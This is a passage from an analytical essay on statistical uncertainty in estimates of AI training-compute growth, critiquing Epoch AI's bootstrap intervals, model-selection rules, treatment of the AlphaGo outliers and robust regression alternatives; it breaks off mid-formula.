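In an ordinary bootstrap, the analyst fits the same type of curve to every resample, over the same dates and with the same models excluded. The interval shows how much the slope varies depending on which models are sampled, but not how much it would change with a different type of curve, date range or set of exclusions.

Epoch's straight-line fit to frontier models from 2010 to May 2024 gives growth of 5.3x/year, with an interval of 4.9x to 5.7x. Epoch's preferred rate since 2018 is 4.2x/year, well outside that interval. The two figures are compatible because 5.3x is an average over fourteen years, while 4.2x is the slope of the later part of a line with a kink, and Epoch thinks that growth slowed. But a forecaster who treated 4.9x as a cautious lower bound would project 2,800-fold growth over five years, more than twice the 1,300-fold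 growth at 4.2x/year. The kinked line also had a better BIC score than the straight one in every resample, so the interval around 5.3x is narrow even though the straight line was the worse model by Epoch's own test.

A partial solution is to choose the curve again for each bootstrap resample, using whichever type fits it best. For notable models, the kinked line had a better BIC score than the straight one in 42% of resamples. If Epoch had chosen the curve separately for each resample, the interval would have reflected slopes from both types and been wider than the published 3.7x to 4.6x/year.

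Epoch AI partly did this in a comparison of Chinese and non-Chinese models that used data from January 2025. It searched for the best break date, then "bootstrapped this entire process" 1,000 times. It seems to have chosen between a straight and a kinked line after the bootstrap. For non-Chinese models it selected a straight line with growth of 4.8x/year, because its rules favoured the simpler curve when scores were close. Choosing by the lowest BIC score alone would have given a kink in December 2019 and growth of 4.3x/year since then.

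Some choices are hard to include in a bootstrap. In 2022, Epoch's researchers judged from a chart which models were outliers, then picked numerical thresholds that matched their judgement. A bootstrap can reapply those thresholds to each resample, but it cannot repeat the inspection that led to them.

Overlapping intervals are also a poor test of whether two specifications give different results, because the two fits usually share most of their AI models. Cottier and colleagues found that training costs grew 2.4x/year, with a 90% interval from 2.0x to 2.9x. Without the models trained on Google's TPU chips, whose costs are harder to estimate, growth was 3.0x/year, with an interval from 2.4x to 3.7x. The intervals overlap, but the difference was significant (p < 0.01) in a test that allowed for the correlation between the two sets of residuals.

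An analyst can also use the bootstrap to compare two growth rates by fitting both trend lines to each resample, recording the difference between their slopes, and taking the quantiles of the differences. Epoch AI did this to compare the trend in recorded training compute with the trend in the product of chip speed, chip quantity and training time. The 90% interval for the difference was −0.4 to 0.7, so there was no reason in the data to think that the two growth rates differed.

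### Models are not independent

The ordinary bootstrap resamples models individually. Like the standard error formula, it therefore understates the uncertainty when models from the same developer or chip generation tend to fall on the same side of the trend line.

A standard approximation for the loss of information is:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of models in each group, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of models in the same group. With five models per group and a correlation of 0.5, the denominator is 3, so the effective sample size is a third of the number of models. Standard errors then grow by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. Widening Epoch's interval for frontier models by this factor on the log scale changes it from 4.9x to 5.7x per year to about 4.6x to 6.0x. The factor of a third is illustrative, and the true correlation could be higher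 or lower.

The approximation works best for groups whose members also have similar dates, such as models trained on the same generation of chips. An error shared by the newest generation changes the slope of the line. If a developer has released models throughout the period and always uses more compute than its rivals, its shared error mainly raises the line and has less effect on the slope. If a developer entered the field recently, all its models are near the end of the line, so its shared error affects the slope more, as it does for a chip generation.

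The cluster bootstrap deals with this by resampling whole groups. To group by developer, the analyst draws as many developers as the dataset contains, with replacement, and includes every model from each one drawn. A developer drawn twice contributes all its models twice. The rest of the procedure is unchanged. Because models with a shared error now enter or leave a resample together, the slopes vary more and the interval is wider.

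MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) point out two weaknesses of this method in *Cluster-Robust Inference*. The number of observations changes from draw to draw unless all groups are the same size, and the largest groups can be over-represented in some draws and under-represented in others. They endorse earlier advice to inspect the distribution of the bootstrap estimates before relying on it. These problems are relevant to frontier AI because a few companies train most of the largest models. One draw might include Google three times and OpenAI not at all. The number of groups also replaces the number of models as the sample size, so a dataset of a hundred models from ten developers would have the same small-sample problem that Hesterberg describes.

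MacKinnon and colleagues use "block bootstrap" as another name for resampling by group, but in work on time series it usually means drawing stretches of consecutive observations. For a compute trend, an analyst could fit the line, put the residuals in date order, and cut them into blocks of, say, one year. Each resample then draws blocks at random and adds their residuals back to the line at the original dates. Runs of models above or below the trend stay together, and no resample loses the most recent years. The blocks need to be longer than the typical run, but fourteen years of data contain only seven two-year blocks. Moving residuals between dates also assumes that models scatter equally in every period, an assumption the ordinary bootstrap avoids.

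### Choosing the top ten before or after resampling

To estimate frontier growth, the analyst first has to pick out the frontier models. Cottier and colleagues reduced 276 models to 41 this way. The analyst can select the frontier models once and resample that list, or resample the full database and select the top ten again in each draw.

Selecting the frontier models before resampling treats membership of the frontier as certain. Resampling first leaves about 37% of the models out of each draw, so models that originally ranked below tenth move up to fill the gaps. The interval then also reflects the chance that the database is missing some models.

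Resampling before selecting the top ten requires a rule for duplicates. If a model drawn twice takes two of the ten places, the cut-off stays near the original tenth place on average. If it takes only one, the cut-off falls to about the original sixteenth place, because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct models. The growth rate would probably change little, since in Epoch's 2024 analysis it was 5.27x/year for the top ten and 5.31x/year for the top sixteen. The width of the interval could change more, because each resample would have a different frontier.

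Hesterberg generally advises resampling in the same way that the original data were produced. That favours selecting the top models before resampling if the database contains nearly all the largest models, and Cottier and colleagues chose the top-ten rule partly because it depends only on whether those models are in the data. If many are missing, resampling first looks more suitable. However, developers do not withhold compute figures at random, so deleting models at random does not reproduce the real gaps well. The bootstrap also fails for the maximum of a sample, because no draw can contain a model larger than the largest in the data, and more than a third of draws omit that model. A top-ten cut-off has a milder form of the same problem. Selecting first and checking separately for missing models is therefore safer.

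Epoch's 2024 article describes bootstrapping "the sample" 1,000 times, which could mean resampling before or after applying the top-ten filter. In its comparison of Chinese and non-Chinese models, Epoch describes the filter as part of preparing the data, before it mentions the bootstrap. This suggests that Epoch filtered first, but confirming this would require checking its published code.

### Intervals at 80%, 90% and 95%

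Epoch's publications use different confidence levels. The 2022 paper uses 95% intervals, most of the 2024 analysis uses 90%, and the breakdown of compute into chips and training time gives the 10th and 90th percentiles, which form an 80% interval. The table converts one estimate from each to the 90% level, assuming the slopes are normally distributed.

| Epoch AI estimate | Published level | Published interval | At 90% |
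|---|---|---|---|
| All models, 2010 to 2022 | 95% | 3.8x to 5.3x/year | 3.9x to 5.1x/year |
| Notable models, 2010 to May 2024 | 90% | 3.7x to 4.6x/year | 3.7x to 4.6x/year |
| Frontier models since 2018 (chips and training time) | 80% | 3.7x to 4.6x/year | 3.6x to 4.8x/year |

The last two rows have the same published interval to one decimal place, but the frontier estimate is less certain.

The 2024 analysis is also inconsistent about the confidence level of its intervals. In the appendix, Epoch writes that the quantiles are for an 80% interval, but the tables below are labeled 90% in their headings. The summary of results gives 80% intervals of 3.1x to 7.3x/year for recent top language models and 4.8x to 10.1x for Meta's models, while the main text gives the same ranges, rounded in Meta's case, as 90% intervals. The interval for the date of the frontier slowdown, October 2016 to August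 2019, is labeled 80% in the text and 90% in the table.

The 90% label is probably correct, because Epoch uses it in nearly all of the main text and in the table headings. If the true level is 80%, the 90% interval for frontier growth from 2010 to 2024 would be about 4.8x to 5.8x per year instead of 4.9x to 5.7x. For growth since 2018 it would be 3.4x to 5.1x instead of 3.6x to 4.9x, and for recent top language models about 2.7x to 8x instead of 3.1x to 7.3x.

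## Which models are included in the fit

Changing which models are included in the fit can shift an estimated growth rate well outside its bootstrap interval. In 2024, Epoch AI fitted straight lines to several sets of models from one database, and the growth factors ranged from 4.1x to 10.9x per year.

| Models in the fit | Start (all end by May 2024) | Growth factor | 90% interval | Doubling time (months) |
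|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 | 4.1x/year | 3.7x to 4.6x | 5.9 |
| Running top ten | 2010 | 5.3x/year | 4.9x to 5.7x | 5.0 |
| Notable language models | June 2017 | 9.5x/year | 7.4x to 12.2x | 3.7 |
| OpenAI's top models | August 2017 | 5.3x/year | 2.5x to 10.2x | 5.0 |
| Google DeepMind's top models | July 2012 | 4.9x/year | 3.8x to 6.1x | 5.2 |
| Meta AI's top models | July 2015 | 7.1x/year | 4.8x to 10.1x | 4.2 |
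| OpenAI's five flagship GPT models | 2018 | 10.9x/year | 4.0x to 62.6x | 3.5 |

The top row includes every notable model with a release date and a compute estimate. In 2024, the citation criterion for notability was more than 1,000 citations.

Frontier models are those that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they were released. They stay in the sample even after larger models push them out of the top ten. Each company fit applies the same rule to that company's releases.

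Which models to include depends partly on the question. Someone studying influential research in general needs the notable models, while a regulator who wants to know when developers will pass a legal threshold needs the largest ones. But the inclusion rule can also change the slope for statistical reasons unrelated to how fast any developer scaled up.

### Selecting models on their compute

Selection on the outcome occurs when the quantity being studied, here training compute, affects whether a model is included in the sample. The simplest case is a fixed minimum. Epoch AI labels models above 10^23 FLOP as large-scale, and a line fitted only to those models would understate growth.

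Suppose that average log compute rises from 21 to 24 in five years, which is 4x/year, and that models scatter around the average with a standard deviation of 1.5 OOMs. At the start, only 9% of models pass the floor, and their average log compute is 23.7. Five years later, three-quarters pass, and their average is 24.6. The average compute of models above the floor seems to grow by 0.19 OOMs per year, or 1.5x/year, although the average across all models grew 4x/year. A cut-off that rises with the largest models avoids most of this bias, which is a good reason to define the frontier by rank.

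Notability now depends partly on compute. According to Epoch AI's documentation, a model also qualifies if training it cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater. The citation requirement has risen to 5,000. When a family contains several related models, the database favors the one that used the most compute.

The cost criterion biases the slope upward, the opposite of a fixed floor's effect, because it adds expensive models and removes none. Hardly any model from the early 2010s cost $1 million to train, so the added models are mostly recent. Epoch AI's newer fit to 428 notable models, the latest from September 2025, gives 4.7x/year with an interval from 4.3x to 5.2x (the accompanying headline still gives 4.4x), compared with 4.1x/year in the 2024 fit. It is unclear how much of the increase comes from the new criterion,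 because Epoch also added sixteen months of data and revised some compute estimates.

Kumar and Manning point out that models several orders of magnitude below the frontier are less likely to meet the notability criteria. They add up the compute of all notable models released each year, and find that this total grew 6.3x/year from 2017 to 2023. The largest runs make up most of the total, with models within a factor of ten of Gemini Ultra accounting for about 90% of it in 2023. The total also rises when the database gains more models of the same size, so it is a poor guide to how fast individual runs are growing.

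### A thin early database

The frontier might grow faster than the average notable model because the leading developers scaled up faster. The top-ten rule could also produce this pattern by becoming stricter as the database grows.

If the ranking starts in 2010, the first ten models in Epoch AI's list of notable models, released between May 2010 and October 2011, are in the running top ten by default, including one that used only 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP. The next eleven also qualify, so every model in the list up to August 2013 counts as a frontier model. The first that doesn't qualify is a University of Oxford language model from October 2013. Of the 22 models in the list from 2025, only five qualify. The frontier line is therefore fitted to all the listed models in the early years, but only to those that used the most compute in later years. Including models from before 2010 in the ranking would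 raise the early cut-off somewhat.

The number of models matters even without this starting effect, because the largest of many models tends to be further above average than the largest of a few. The largest of ten values from a normal distribution is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 54 is about 2.3 above it. Epoch's list has ten models from 2013 and 54 from 2024. With a constant standard deviation of 1.8 OOMs, roughly what the scatter of notable models implies, the gap between the year's largest model and the average would grow by about 1.3 OOMs over those eleven years. If the average grew 4.1x/year, the largest model would then grow 5.4x/year. This probably overstates the effect, since in recent years the list has a longer tail of small models than of large ones. Even so, much of the gap between 4.1x and 5.3x could come from the number of models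 alone.

Whether that makes 5.3x/year misleading depends on why the list grew. If more teams were training notable models, the frontier really did rise faster, because more teams had a chance to train an unusually large one. If the database is missing models from the early years, part of the measured growth is an artefact of the missing data. Both are probably true to some extent. Epoch AI describes its coverage of language and vision models as most thorough since 2018, and fair but less thorough from 2010 to 2018.

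The top-ten rule protects least against missing small models in the years when almost every model qualifies. Missing small models have less effect on the estimate of growth among frontier models since 2018, which Epoch AI puts at 4.17x/year, though Epoch also thinks that growth itself slowed around then.

### Changing the size of the top group

Ten is an arbitrary number, so Epoch AI repeated its 2010 to 2024 fit for every group size N from five to twenty. The slope ranged from 5.15x/year at N = 11 to 5.44x/year at N = 17.

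| N | Growth factor | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.32x/year | 4.85x to 5.76x |
| 10 | 5.27x/year | 4.83x to 5.67x |
| 11 | 5.15x/year | 4.75x to 5.59x |
| 15 | 5.32x/year | 4.86x to 5.79x |
| 17 | 5.44x/year | 4.95x to 5.95x |
| 20 | 5.43x/year | 5.00x to 5.89x |

After five years of growth, the highest and lowest of these rates give compute estimates that differ by a factor of 1.3, so the choice of ten did not produce the 5.3x/year result. The test is weaker evidence that 5.3x/year is the correct growth rate, because the samples overlap. Every model in the running top five is also in the top ten and the top twenty, so an error in the compute estimate of a very large model affects every row. The samples also draw on the same small set of early models. With N = 5, fifteen of the 21 models up to August 2013 would still qualify, and a larger N includes more.

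Each slope is also an average over fourteen years, so the agreement between rows doesn't show whether growth was constant. For every N, a line with a jump fitted better than a straight line.

Epoch AI separately compared N = 5, 10 and 15 using models from 2018 onwards, when coverage is better, and found no statistically significant differences in slope. The result is less stable when only the single largest model is counted. In its comparison of Chinese and non-Chinese developers, Epoch AI found that since late 2021 the compute record outside China had grown 4.2x/year, while the top ten there had grown 4.8x/year. In China the figures were 3.1x and 2.9x/year. Epoch considers the trends not highly sensitive to this choice, but using 4.8x instead of 4.2x/year roughly doubles a five-year projection.

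Epoch AI has used different values of N. In January 2025, its dataset page defined frontier models as the top five at release, and the current version uses the top ten. Its study of training time and the 5x/year figure on its dashboard both use the five largest language models. Judging by these tests, changing N from five to ten matters much less than whether the ranking covers all AI models or only language models.

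### The 2022 split by Z-score

Instead of ranking models, Epoch AI's 2022 paper compared each one with others from about the same time. With y as the logarithm of training compute:

Z = (y − average y of models released within two years) / standard deviation of y for those models

A model with Z = 1 is one standard deviation above the average for its time. In the paper, models with Z of at least 0.76 are large-scale, those between −2 and 0.76 are regular-scale, and those below −2 are excluded as outliers. The width of the window is uncertain. The paper's table of definitions gives two years, its text gives 1.5 years for the low outliers, and Epoch AI's 2024 article refers to a "2 year period window", which could mean one year on either side.

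The Epoch researchers chose the threshold of 0.76 to match their reading of a chart, and it has no theoretical basis. About 22% of a normal distribution lies above 0.76, so the rule would label some models "large-scale" in any dataset, including one with a single smooth trend. The rule is therefore not evidence of a separate group, and the researchers argued for one mainly on the basis of spending. Companies had begun to spend far more on some projects than earlier trends would have suggested, with rough estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar (DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system) and $4.6 million for GPT-3. The researchers were not confident in the distinction and listed thirteen models that could reasonably go in either group.

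In the paper's main results, the 16 large-scale models released since September 2015 have a doubling time of 9.9 months (2.3x/year), while the 72 regular-scale models since 2010 have one of 5.7 months (4.3x/year). The researchers also tried lower thresholds on models from 2016 to 2022:

| Threshold | Large-scale models | Doubling time (months) | Regular-scale models | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
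| 0.76 | 20 | 10.3 | 63 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 26 | 10.7 | 57 | 6.0 |
| 0.54 | 32 | 11.6 | 51 | 6.7 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.76 to 0.54 adds twelve models to the large-scale group and reduces its growth from 2.2x to 2.0x per year, which lengthens the doubling time from about 10.5 to 12 months. That change is small compared with the 95% interval at 0.76, which runs from 7.6 to 21.9 months. The sample and the estimate also vary with the threshold fixed at 0.76, where the paper's tables give doubling times of 9.9 months for 16 models, 10.3 for 20 and 10.7 for 19.

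At every threshold, the large-scale group grows more slowly than the rest, and the way the Z-score is calculated may contribute to this. Models released at the end of the dataset have no later models to compare with, so their window covers only the previous two years. If average compute grows by 0.6 OOMs per year, the average over that window is about 0.6 OOMs lower than over a window centred on the release date. The cut-off is then about four times too low, so smaller models enter the large-scale group at the end of the period and flatten its trend line.

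Separating the large-scale models from the rest does not change the overall trend. In the same paper, the doubling time from 2010 to 2022 is 5.6 months both for all 98 models and for the 77 that remain without the large-scale ones. For 2016 to 2022 alone, removing the large-scale models shortens the doubling time from 6.7 to 5.9 months. The split matters most to anyone who uses the large-scale trend as the growth rate of the frontier.

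In 2024, Epoch AI measured the effect of the definition by applying the old rule to its new data. Between 2010 and May 2024, training compute grew 3.7x/year for models above the 0.76 threshold, with a 90% interval from 3.4x to 4.0x, and 5.3x/year for the running top ten. The intervals do not overlap, even though the database, dates and type of curve were the same. Over five years, the two rates give about 690-fold and 4,200-fold growth.

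The two rules most likely give different slopes because they differ in how strict they are in the early years. The Z-score rule selects roughly the top fifth of models in every period, so its cut-off rises with the average, and its slope of 3.7x/year is close to the 4.1x/year for all notable models. The top-ten rule includes nearly every model in the early years but only the largest in later years.

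Epoch prefers the top ten because outliers and small models affect it less. One enormous run raises the average and standard deviation of its window, which makes it harder for nearby models to qualify, but it takes only one place in a top ten. Adding a hundred small models lowers the Z-score cut-off but leaves a full top ten unchanged. These are good reasons to use the top ten for recent years, but they are less persuasive for 2010 to 2013, when the Z-score at least excluded small models.

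### Language models and catching up

Epoch AI started its language-model fit in June 2017, when Google researchers published the Transformer, because it had compute estimates for only 21 earlier notable language models. In that fit, training compute grew 9.5x/year, more than twice the rate for all notable models. In Epoch AI's 2022 data, which begin in 2009, compute doubled every 4.8 months (5.7x/year) for language models and every 6.0 months for vision models.

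A group that starts behind the rest of the field and draws level with it must grow faster while it catches up. If the field grows by a factor of g per year, and the group closes a gap of G times over T years, then:

growth factor of the group = g × G^(1/T)

With g = 4.1 and T = 6.9 years, the length of Epoch's fit, growth of 9.5x/year corresponds to closing a gap of about 330 times. Gaps that large existed. GPT-1, released in June 2018, used 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP according to Epoch AI's list, about 1/480 as much as ResNeXt-101 32x48d, an image-recognition model from the previous month. Two years later, GPT-3 used more compute than any earlier model.

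The mix of models also changed. Of the 26 language models in the list from June 2017 to the end of 2018, fifteen used less than 10^18 FLOP, and many of these were small recurrent networks (an older design than the Transformer) tested on modest text datasets. No language model in the list from 2023 onwards used so little. Without these small models, the average at the end of the period is higher, even if the developers of large models do nothing differently.

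The 9.5x/year growth rate is a poor basis for a forecast because it includes language models catching up with the overall frontier, which can happen only once. In Epoch's fit to the ten largest language models, growth slows to about 5x/year around mid-2020, when they reached that frontier.

The order in which an analyst applies the filters can remove the catch-up period altogether. When Epoch AI selects language models first, takes their running top ten and fits a single straight line, it gets growth of 10.0x/year since June 2017. For its comparison with China, it first took the top ten across all types of AI and then kept the language and multimodal models released since 2018, which gave growth of 4.8x/year outside China. This order mainly dropped language models from before 2020 that were still far below the frontier. The two samples also cover different dates and countries, but the order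 of the filters probably explains most of the gap. Ranking all AI models first is better for estimating how fast the largest runs grow, because a language model then qualifies only if it is in that overall top ten.

### Single companies

Fitting each company separately shows whether individual developers match the industry's growth rate, but the samples are much smaller. OpenAI's interval of 2.5x to 10.2x/year includes the central estimate of every other set in the table except the GPT models, so the fit cannot distinguish between those growth rates. Epoch AI concluded that 5x/year might also apply to individual companies. The wide intervals are consistent with this but do not establish it. Epoch AI left out Anthropic because the company was newer and had released fewer models.

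The analyst also has to decide which models belong to a company. Epoch counted Google Brain, DeepMind, Google Research and Google as one developer, even before Brain and DeepMind merged in April 2023. For OpenAI, it excluded a model from the paper that introduced Adam, a widely used training method, because the paper came out before OpenAI officially started and was meant to demonstrate the method. Epoch's list puts that model at 6.2 × 10^14 FLOP in December 2014, about a million times less than OpenAI's first Dota 2 system in August 2017. The exclusion is sensible, and including the model would have put an extreme point at the start of the OpenAI line, where leverage is highest.

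The five flagship GPT models are the narrowest set and have the fastest growth. They are presumably GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, since their compute figures in Epoch's list give 11.8x/year, close to the published 10.9x. Compute grew about 130x/year from GPT-1 to GPT-3, while OpenAI was moving from small experiments to the largest training run in the world, and 4.5x/year from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The line through all five models averages those two periods, so its slope matches neither.

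## AlphaGo and other outliers

In 2017 DeepMind trained two Go-playing programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, with far more compute than any earlier model. Excluding these two runs can raise the fitted growth rate, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the years the fit covers.

AlphaGo Master beat leading professionals 60–0 in online games that ended in January 2017. By one reader's count from Epoch's 2022 dataset, it used 22 times as much compute as any earlier model. AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, used about twice as much as Master and held the record until August 2021. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) lists the pair as the first models above 10^23 FLOP. The next model at a similar scale, Google's chatbot Meena, came out in 2020.

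Both the size of Master's lead and the length of the record depend on uncertain estimates. The previous record-holder was probably Google's 2016 translation system, which OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) puts at 6.9 × 10^21 FLOP. OpenAI multiplied its estimate for a research version by about 32, the geometric mean of 10 and 100, because the production version had trained on far more data. Master's lead would be sevenfold with a multiplier of 100 and seventyfold with a multiplier of 10. The length of the record depends on how much compute GPT-3 used. The Alignment Forum critique put GPT-3 at 1.5 times AlphaGo Zero, which would end the record in May 2020. In 2024, Epoch AI also treated GPT-3 as the largest model of its time.

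### Where the compute went

AlphaGo Zero learned Go only by playing against itself, starting from random moves. Before each move, a search program ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, and the neural network evaluated one new position in each. The network then learned to predict the moves the search had favoured and the winner of the game.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, report 29 million self-play games over 40 days, and 3.1 million training batches of 2,048 positions each. Assuming 200 moves per game, and counting each training position as three forward passes:

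self-play ≈ 29 million × 200 × 1,600 ≈ 9.3 × 10^12 forward passes

training ≈ 3.1 million × 2,048 × 3 ≈ 1.9 × 10^10 forward passes

Generating the games therefore took nearly 500 times as much compute as learning from them. AlphaZero, the more general program that DeepMind announced in December 2017, also used far more compute to generate games than to learn from them. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) gives roughly 1.5 million chip-hours for AlphaZero's self-play in Go, or about twelve days on the 5,000 chips that DeepMind used to generate games. DeepMind trained the network on 64 chips of a newer type.

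The 40-day record run was also much longer than DeepMind needed to reach superhuman play. In an earlier three-day run, a network half as deep played 4.9 million games, then won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The 40-day run had six times as many games and a network twice as deep, so it used roughly twelve times as much compute. If the 40-day run used 2 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP, the three-day run used about 2 × 10^22. That is only three times as much as Google's translation system used, so AlphaGo Zero would hardly have counted as an outlier at that size.

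### Why the same points can steepen or flatten a trend

A point far above the trend steepens the fitted line if it falls near the end of the period and flattens it if it falls near the start. Suppose that one model comes out every quarter and that compute grows exactly 4x/year (a doubling time of 6.0 months), except that the models of January and October 2017 use 20 times as much compute as the trend predicts. A line fitted from July 2012 to January 2018 then gives 4.9x/year (5.2 months), and one fitted from January 2016 to January 2022 gives 3.5x/year (6.6 months).

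OpenAI's 2018 trend ends with the outlier. Its chart has fifteen systems, including AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero but not AlphaGo Master, so AlphaGo Zero is the only one of the two disputed points that affected the fit. It also affected OpenAI's headline figure, growth of more than 300,000 times from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. That is 18.2 doublings in 61 months, or one every 3.4 months, which matches the published doubling time only because the calculation ends on the most extreme model of the period.

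Analysts who began their fits in late 2015 or 2016 had the opposite problem, because the AlphaGo models fell near the start of their data. The reader who calculated Master's 22-fold lead suggested this was one reason the large-scale trend in Epoch's 2022 paper looked so shallow. One of the paper's researchers was sympathetic to the view that both models were off-trend, but replied that including them mainly added noise and didn't change the median slope.

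### Record-setting models from 2016 to 2022

Outliers distort a fit most when it includes only record-setting models, because that sample is small and certain to include any extreme model. Epoch AI ran this fit in 2022 with and without the two AlphaGo models.

| Record-setting models, 2016 to 2022 | Number of models | Doubling time (months) | Published 95% interval | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Master and Zero included | 7 | 8.5 | 2.3 to 19.3 | 0.66 |
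| AlphaGo Master and Zero excluded | 9 | 7.5 | 6.1 to 7.1 (misprint) | 0.93 |

Removing AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero raises the number of record-setting models from seven to nine, because a model sets a record only if it exceeds every earlier one. Five of the original seven remain, so the other four must be models that the AlphaGo pair had kept from setting records. GPT-3 is presumably one of them, since AlphaGo Zero ranked above it in that dataset. The two fits therefore differ by six models, so comparing them measures more than the effect of removing two points.

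The central estimates are close, at 2.7x/year with the AlphaGo models and 3.0x/year without, but the uncertainty changes much more. The seven-model fit barely constrains the rate, since its doubling-time interval of 2.3 to 19.3 months corresponds to growth of 1.5x to 37x per year. The rise in R² from 0.66 to 0.93 is weaker evidence for excluding the AlphaGo models than it looks, because dropping the points furthest from a line usually improves the fit, even without a good reason to drop them.

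The published figures contain two errors. With the AlphaGo models included, the paper's text describes a "one-year doubling time", but its table gives 8.5 months. With them excluded, the table gives an estimate of 7.5 months but an upper bound of 7.1. The lowest slope in that row, 0.3 OOMs per year, implies an upper bound of about 12 months. This is approximate, because the table also gives 0.3 as the lowest slope with the models included, where the upper bound of 19.3 months corresponds to 0.19.

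### Frontier models from 2010 to 2024

Epoch AI's straight-line fit to the running top ten gives growth of 5.26x/year from 2010 to May 2024 with the AlphaGo models and 5.30x/year without them. AlphaGo Master (January 2017) and AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) have little effect on the slope because they fall close to the period's midpoint, March 2017.

The two AlphaGo models do increase the scatter around the trend. In Epoch's cross-validation, the mean squared error of the straight line is 0.74 with them and 0.53 without them. The rough prediction interval calculated earlier, a factor of 16 either side of the trend, used the lower figure. The higher figure widens it to a factor of 26. The wider interval is the better guide to how far the next very large run might depart from the trend, because AlphaGo Master is an example of such a departure.

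### Models with unusually little compute

At the other end, Epoch's 2022 paper drops any model with a Z-score below −2. Epoch AI reports that these models often come from relatively new domains, such as poker, hide-and-seek and Hanabi, a cooperative card game. The number removed is unclear. The text gives five out of 123, a chart caption gives seven, and the fits for 1952–2009 and 2010–2022 together use 117 models, which implies six.

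In a normal distribution, 2.3% of values, or about three in 123, fall more than two standard deviations below the mean, so a rule that excludes such values would remove a few models from almost any dataset.

Epoch's researchers did not apply a matching rule to high-compute models because those were the ones they wanted to study. That is a sensible reason to keep the largest runs, but trimming only the low side of the data raises the trend line, and it changes the slope if the small models cluster in certain years. For example, if 98 models are spread evenly over twelve years with a doubling time of 5.6 months, adding back five models, each four orders of magnitude below the trend and released three years after the midpoint, lengthens the doubling time to about 6.0 months. The effect is modest, but similar in size to others that analysts argue over.

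Game-playing systems were outliers at both the low and high ends of training compute. The outlier rule removes small systems built for new games as unrepresentative, but the paper's main fits keep AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which may be just as unrepresentative of other AI models.

### Whether to exclude the AlphaGo models

Epoch excluded the two models from its preferred frontier trend in 2024 mainly because they are "non-central examples of modern machine learning", trained by intensive reinforcement learning with most of the compute used on simulated games. That description is accurate, but it has become a weaker reason to exclude them. The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts compute used to generate synthetic training data, and AlphaGo's self-play was similar. An analyst who counts that compute for a language model needs some further justification for excluding AlphaGo because of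 it.

A better argument for excluding these runs is that two runs by one company in one field are a poor guide to how fast the industry was scaling up. Rahman and colleagues found no game-playing model above 10^23 FLOP after AlphaGo Zero, while language models reached that scale in 2020 and many more followed.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program from 2019, complicates this. One public calculation assumes 12 agents, each trained for 44 days on 32 chip boards at 33% utilisation, and gets 2 × 10^23 FLOP, about the same as AlphaGo Zero. Rahman and colleagues' dataset has no entry for AlphaStar, so Epoch's estimate must have been below 10^23. Even if the higher figure is right, this successor to AlphaGo Zero came from the same company and was the last program of its kind at that scale.

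The main objection to excluding AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero is that they were real training runs and the largest in the world, so dropping them from a study of the largest models looks like removing inconvenient data. In 2018 OpenAI regarded them as the most visible example of massively parallel training, and thought that other applications might already be running at that scale. On that view they were early examples of what was coming, though the later record gives this limited support, since others took more than two years to match them. They belong in the data when the question is how large a run anyone might attempt, but they mostly distort estimates of the usual rate of growth.

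Critics can also object that analysts chose these exclusions after seeing the chart. Applying the low-compute rule in reverse, by dropping models with a Z-score above 2, would not resolve this objection. Epoch's 2022 line for all models passes through about 10^20 FLOP in October 2017, and AlphaGo Zero is 3.3 to 3.5 orders of magnitude above it. If models scatter by 1.5 to 1.8 orders of magnitude, its Z-score is between 1.8 and 2.3, so a small change in the window or the compute estimate would determine whether it stays. Excluding the pair is a judgement about what kind of models they were, and analysts should present it as one.

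On balance, excluding these outliers is reasonable for fits that start between 2016 and 2018, where they have high leverage and the aim is to describe how developers in general scaled up. Excluding them makes almost no difference to the straight-line fit from 2010.

### Methods that limit the influence of outliers

An analyst can avoid deciding which models to exclude by using a method that is less sensitive to outliers. The table compares several methods on an invented series of seven models, one a year from 2016 to 2022. Compute grows exactly 4x/year, except that the 2017 and 2018 models use 20 times as much compute as the trend predicts.

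| Method | Estimated growth |
|---|---|
| Least squares, all seven models | 2.9x/year |
| Least squares without the 2016 model | 2.0x/year |
| Least squares without the 2017 model | 3.4x/year |
| Least squares without the 2018 model | 3.1x/year |
| Least squares without the 2017 and 2018 models | 4.0x/year |
| Huber regression, threshold 0.3 OOMs | 3.3x/year |
| Theil–Sen slope | 4.0x/year |

**Leave-one-out fits** repeat the regression once for each model, omitting a different one each time, to check whether any single model controls the result. This works well for a lone outlier but can fail for a pair, because each one stays in the data while the other is out. In the example, removing the 2016 model changes the estimate most, from 2.9x to 2.0x/year, which is further from the truth because that model is exactly on trend. The AlphaGo models are a pair, so a check on them has to remove both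 together.

The same check came up in a dispute over a related trend, in the discussion of *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. A commenter noted that dropping two data points lowered a headline slope from 1.76 to 1.64. The commenter suspected that both points came from a single model, Grok 3, and preferred the median slope because outliers affect it less.

**The Theil–Sen slope** uses a median in a similar way. The analyst calculates the slope between every pair of models and takes the middle value:

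Theil–Sen slope = median of (y_j − y_i) / (t_j − t_i) over all pairs of models

The seven models in the example form 21 pairs. Eleven pairs have the true slope, eight are too flat and two are too steep, so the median slope is correct. Real models do not lie exactly on a line, so the method would recover their trend only approximately. In large samples it can withstand extreme values in up to about 29% of the data. Two outliers among seven records are almost at that limit, while two among a hundred frontier models affect only 4% of the pairs.

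**Huber regression** keeps the squared penalty of least squares for models near the line and switches to a linear one beyond a threshold k. With r as a model's distance from the line:

penalty = r² / 2, if |r| is at most k

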